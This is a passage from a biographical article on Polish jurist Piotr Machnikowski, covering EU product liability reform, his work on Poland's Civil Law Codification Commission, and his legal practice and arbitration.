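The new law may still help the victim in Machnikowski's charger example. The platform stored and delivered the charger, so it would probably count as a fulfilment service provider and be liable if the manufacturer had no importer or representative in the EU. His criticism applies more clearly to a platform that only hosts the listing while the seller ships the charger directly from abroad.

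#### Commercial property

Gerhard Wagner, a German tort scholar, criticised the new Directive in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) for leaving commercial property unprotected. A café owner whose tables burn in a fire caused by a defective kettle still cannot claim for them under the Directive.

In his own article, Machnikowski describes the difficulty of separating private from business property and welcomes the protection of mixed-use goods, but does not call for full coverage of commercial property. The European Law Institute draft he co-wrote did propose full coverage, on the grounds that product liability law no longer exists only to protect consumers and that producers can insure themselves. In its 2023 feedback, the team said it would still have preferred to remove the exclusion but understood the political reasons for keeping it.

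#### The separate AI liability proposal

The Commission's other 2022 proposal, which never became law, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault-based claims over AI under national law. The European Law Institute team had asked why AI should have its own complicated rules when other technologies can be just as opaque. The team preferred to add a chapter to the product liability directive making companies liable for breaching safety duties, whatever technology they used.

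The Commission withdrew the AI proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, as it had announced in its work programme for that year. The 2024 Directive does not include the chapter that the ELI team wanted either. The team's example was a credit-scoring system that rejects creditworthy borrowers. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a borrower who loses money this way needs another basis for a claim, usually in national law.

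## Polish law reform, legal practice and arbitration

Machnikowski sat on Poland's Codification Commission, a body of jurists that prepares civil law reforms for the Minister of Justice, from 2013 to 2015 and rejoined it in 2024. The Commission drafted a bill to write the 2024 Directive into Polish law. EU countries have to do this before companies and courts can fully apply a directive's rules.

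### How the Commission works

A 2002 government regulation, amended in March 2024 and reprinted in Dziennik Ustaw's *Obwieszczenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów z dnia 27 września 2024 r* (2024), sets out its membership and tasks. The Prime Minister appoints the chair on the Minister of Justice's proposal. The Prime Minister also appoints the deputy chair and members, between 8 and 17 people, but the minister must first consult the chair. They must be outstanding scholars or practitioners of civil and commercial law. Since the 2024 amendment they have served for an indefinite time, and the Prime Minister can dismiss them.

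The Commission sets the general direction of reform and drafts the most important statutes, including those that bring Polish law into line with EU law. Small teams write the drafts, which the full Commission debates and adopts. The Commission cannot put a bill before Parliament itself, so the chair sends the draft to the minister, who presents it to the government. Ordinary members receive 3,500 złoty a month.

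### The first term, 2013 to 2015

Machnikowski joined the Commission midway through a term that began in 2011. During that term, the Commission worked mainly on a new Civil Code to replace the 1964 Code, according to its report, *Sprawozdanie z działalności Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego w latach 2011–2015*. It had already published a draft of Book One in 2009, which contains the rules that the rest of the Code relies on, such as who can make a contract and when a contract is void.

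Scholars criticised the 2009 draft, often severely. The Commission had not meant it to be final, because the general rules depend on the later books' provisions on obligations and property. Machnikowski chaired the five-person team responsible for Book One, according to a footnote in the revised draft, which the Commission adopted in 2015.

He also wrote part of the team's published commentary on the draft. His chapter, *Przedawnienie i terminy zawite* (2017), covers the nineteen articles on time limits. Some of these limits let a debtor refuse to pay an old debt, while others extinguish a right.

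The Commission also drafted more immediate reforms. Its report from this period lists the Consumer Rights Act, which Parliament passed on 30 May 2014, among the statutes that began as Commission drafts.

The Commission's term ended on 17 December 2015, when the chair, the deputy and every member lost their posts, according to its report for 2015. Uniwersytet SWPS's *Profesor Marcin Asłanowicz w Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego*, an announcement about another member, attributes the dissolution to Zbigniew Ziobro, then Minister of Justice. Poland had no Civil Law Codification Commission for the next eight years. Parliament never enacted the new Book One, and the 1964 Code remains in force.

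### Reappointment in 2024

Machnikowski was one of eighteen people nominated on 14 May 2024, according to the University of Wrocław's *Our scientist rejoins the Codification Commission of Civil Law*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk appointed them on the proposal of Justice Minister Adam Bodnar, who had consulted the commission's new chair, Marek Safjan, a former judge of the EU's Court of Justice.

Bodnar asked the Commission to look at consumer rights, the civil-law protection of human rights, and rules that Parliament had introduced during the pandemic. He also asked it to improve commercial law for businesses and respond to problems that new technologies, including AI, might cause.

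Machnikowski instead named reforming civil procedure as a priority. He said recent changes had left the procedure far from what legal practice expects and from the protection the state owes its citizens. He also hoped to help modernise the law on business relations.

The National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates Polish judges, challenged the Commission's return by asking the Constitutional Tribunal to review the government's regulations on this commission and three others. As TVP Info reported, the Council argued that the government was not the Council of Ministers described in the Constitution. The Commission nevertheless went on to publish drafts.

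One of them, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy*, would rewrite the Civil Code's rules on limitation, the subject of Machnikowski's 2017 chapter. Its heading names only the Commission. A statement of reasons on the government website gov.pl explains how the existing periods can leave one company paying for another's mistake. For example, a designer's error might force a building contractor to compensate its client in the third year after the designer delivered the plans. If the designer worked under a contract for a specific piece of work, the contractor's claim against the designer will usually have lapsed after two years.

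The same statement criticises unequal limitation periods for claims that arise when a contract turns out to be invalid. Each side must then return what it received. If one side's claim expires first, the other has a reason to delay until it can keep the money it received and still demand its own back.

### Adopting the 2024 Directive

The Commission's draft law on product liability, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), would replace the Civil Code's current rules on the subject with fifteen new articles and add a special procedure for these cases to the Code of Civil Procedure. It would take effect on 9 December 2026, but the old rules would still apply to products already on the market by then.

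The bill has moved slowly. Ewa Rutkowska, a product liability lawyer quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *AI, zegarek czy opaska monitorująca wprowadzi w błąd?* (2026), dates the Commission's first proposals to 2025. DLA Piper's *Product regulation and compliance update series* (2026) reports that a bill with the same main provisions was published on 27 May 2026. The Ministry of Justice published an outline in August. Bankier.pl's *Odszkodowanie za wadliwe oprogramowanie i AI. Resort sprawiedliwości zmienia przepisy* (2026) reported that the ministry sent its bill out for consultation in September. It was still a draft on 5 October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Biegły oceni, czy korzystanie z AI doprowadziło do depresji* (2026).

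If Poland misses the deadline, its courts will have to apply the existing Code and interpret it in line with the new Directive as far as the wording allows. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so someone harmed by defective software might have to wait for the Polish act.

The Commission's part is clear because its name is on every page of its draft. Rzeczpospolita's *Oprogramowanie stanie się w polskim prawie takim samym produktem, jak samochód* (2026) describes the September bill as the ministry's work, but a passage it quotes on defects that arise after sale matches the Commission's draft word for word. Machnikowski's part is undocumented. Neither the draft nor its explanatory statement names individual authors. He was also not the only specialist available, since the ministry's *Notatki biograficzne* on the members include Ewa Bagińska, who wrote the Polish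 report for his 2016 book and also belongs to the European Group on Tort Law.

#### The development risk defence

The Commission's draft keeps the development risk defence, which Polish law already has. It does not use the power in the 2024 Directive to exclude the defence for particular types of product, and it does not include the exception Machnikowski called for in 2024 for products that learn.

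The draft does settle whether courts could choose between the date of sale and the later period of the manufacturer's control, a question that had worried the European Law Institute team. The defence works only if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the danger at either stage. According to the explanatory statement (*Uzasadnienie*) on gov.pl, manufacturers are liable for every defect that was objectively discoverable while they kept control of the product.

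Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027 and can update its software until 2032. In 2029 researchers publish a test that would show the mower can learn to cross footpaths, and in 2030 it injures a child. The company cannot rely on the state of knowledge in 2027, even if it never heard of the test.

Under the statement, the manufacturer also cannot escape liability by arguing that the mower was safe when it left the manufacturer's control, if it later became dangerous because of a feature that made it prone to such changes. This resembles the European Law Institute's 2022 draft, which treated such a design as a defect in itself. But the statement's rule concerns only when the defect arose, so the manufacturer could still argue that nobody was able to discover the defect.

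#### Fitting the Directive into Polish law

The draft uses the term "dangerous", as the Polish Code has since 2000, where the Directive uses "defective". In Polish contract law, a defect usually means that goods do not do what the buyer was promised, whereas liability under these rules depends on safety. A product that fails to work can still count as dangerous if it is meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm that fails to sound during a fire.

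A harder problem was the Directive's rule for claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving their case. It requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Under Polish law, a presumption means inferring one fact from another, but this rule would infer a fact from its own likelihood. The drafters therefore turned the rule into a lower standard of proof and put it in the Code of Civil Procedure. The court must warn the defendant before applying the lower standard and allow time for a reply.

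The Directive offers this help to claimants who still face such difficulty "despite the disclosure of evidence", a phrase the drafters found unclear. On one reading, the court must have ordered the defendant to disclose something. A woman whose heater burned along with its electronic records might then get no help, because nothing would be left to disclose. The drafters prefer the view that she only has to apply for disclosure, but they expect the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

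Their approach to disclosure is more cautious. A claimant could not demand documents before suing, and bailiffs could not seize them if the company disobeyed the court's order. The company would instead face a presumption that its product was dangerous, and perhaps the costs of the case. The drafters thought this was enough to protect claimants and worried that forced disclosure would expose technical secrets.

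The drafters interpret the time limits generously. Claims normally end ten years after a product enters the market, but the limit is 25 years if the nature of a personal injury prevented an earlier claim. The drafters apply the longer limit even when the illness begins after the first ten years, as long as the product had affected the body before then. A patient who falls ill twelve years after receiving defective engineered tissue could therefore still sue, although the claim would be out of time under the 1985 Directive. The drafters rely partly on *Howald Moor v. Switzerland*, a 2014 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on time limits for claims over latent illness.

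These rules will leave some obstacles in Polish courts. The draft covers harm to mental health, for example from using a chatbot, but only if the harm amounts to a medical disorder. Lawyers who spoke to Rzeczpospolita expect that proving the cause will be difficult and will depend on expert witnesses, whom Bagińska had already identified as a weak point in Polish product liability cases. The draft would at least make the case law easier to follow by requiring courts to publish their appeal judgments online.

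### Practice and arbitration

Machnikowski practised on his own for several years before joining the law firm Dentons in 2016. He is of counsel there, a title firms generally give to senior lawyers who are not partners. According to his Legal 500 entry, he belongs to the dispute resolution group and advises on complex litigation.

He has also been an arbitrator at the Court of Arbitration at the Polish Chamber of Commerce in Warsaw since 2011. In arbitration, the parties agree to have private individuals decide their dispute instead of a state court. The decision is binding, and a court can set it aside only on narrow grounds. Machnikowski has chaired tribunals and decided Polish and international cases, both under the rules of permanent arbitration courts and on tribunals that the parties set up for a single dispute.

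According to the European Law Institute, he arbitrates mainly in mergers and acquisitions, construction and infrastructure. The arbitration court's profile also lists insurance, real estate and new technologies. Arbitration is usually confidential, so his decisions are much harder to study than his books, but the subjects can overlap. For example, when the buyer of a company discovers that the seller overstated its profits, the dispute raises the central question of his 2010 book, whether the law should fulfil a disappointed expectation or undo the deal.

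He also sat for a few months on the supervisory board of PGE, a large state-controlled energy group, whose shareholders elected him from 25 June 2015. In Polish companies this board monitors the managers but does not run the business. PGE's notice of his appointment mentions his seat on the Codification Commission and includes his declaration that his other activities did not compete with the company's and that he had no part in a competing business.

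He left after less than eight months. PGE's *Resignation of the member of Supervisory Board* (2016) reports that the company received his resignation on 5 February and that he gave planned new business duties as the reason. The notice does not specify those duties.

Since 2024 Machnikowski has again advised on legislation while practising commercially. His Legal 500 entry, which Dentons supplied, lists both of his terms on the Commission. The regulation provides for members who are practitioners. Marcin Asłanowicz, who was also appointed in 2024, is a partner in a Polish law firm and president of the arbitration court at Lewiatan, an employers' confederation.
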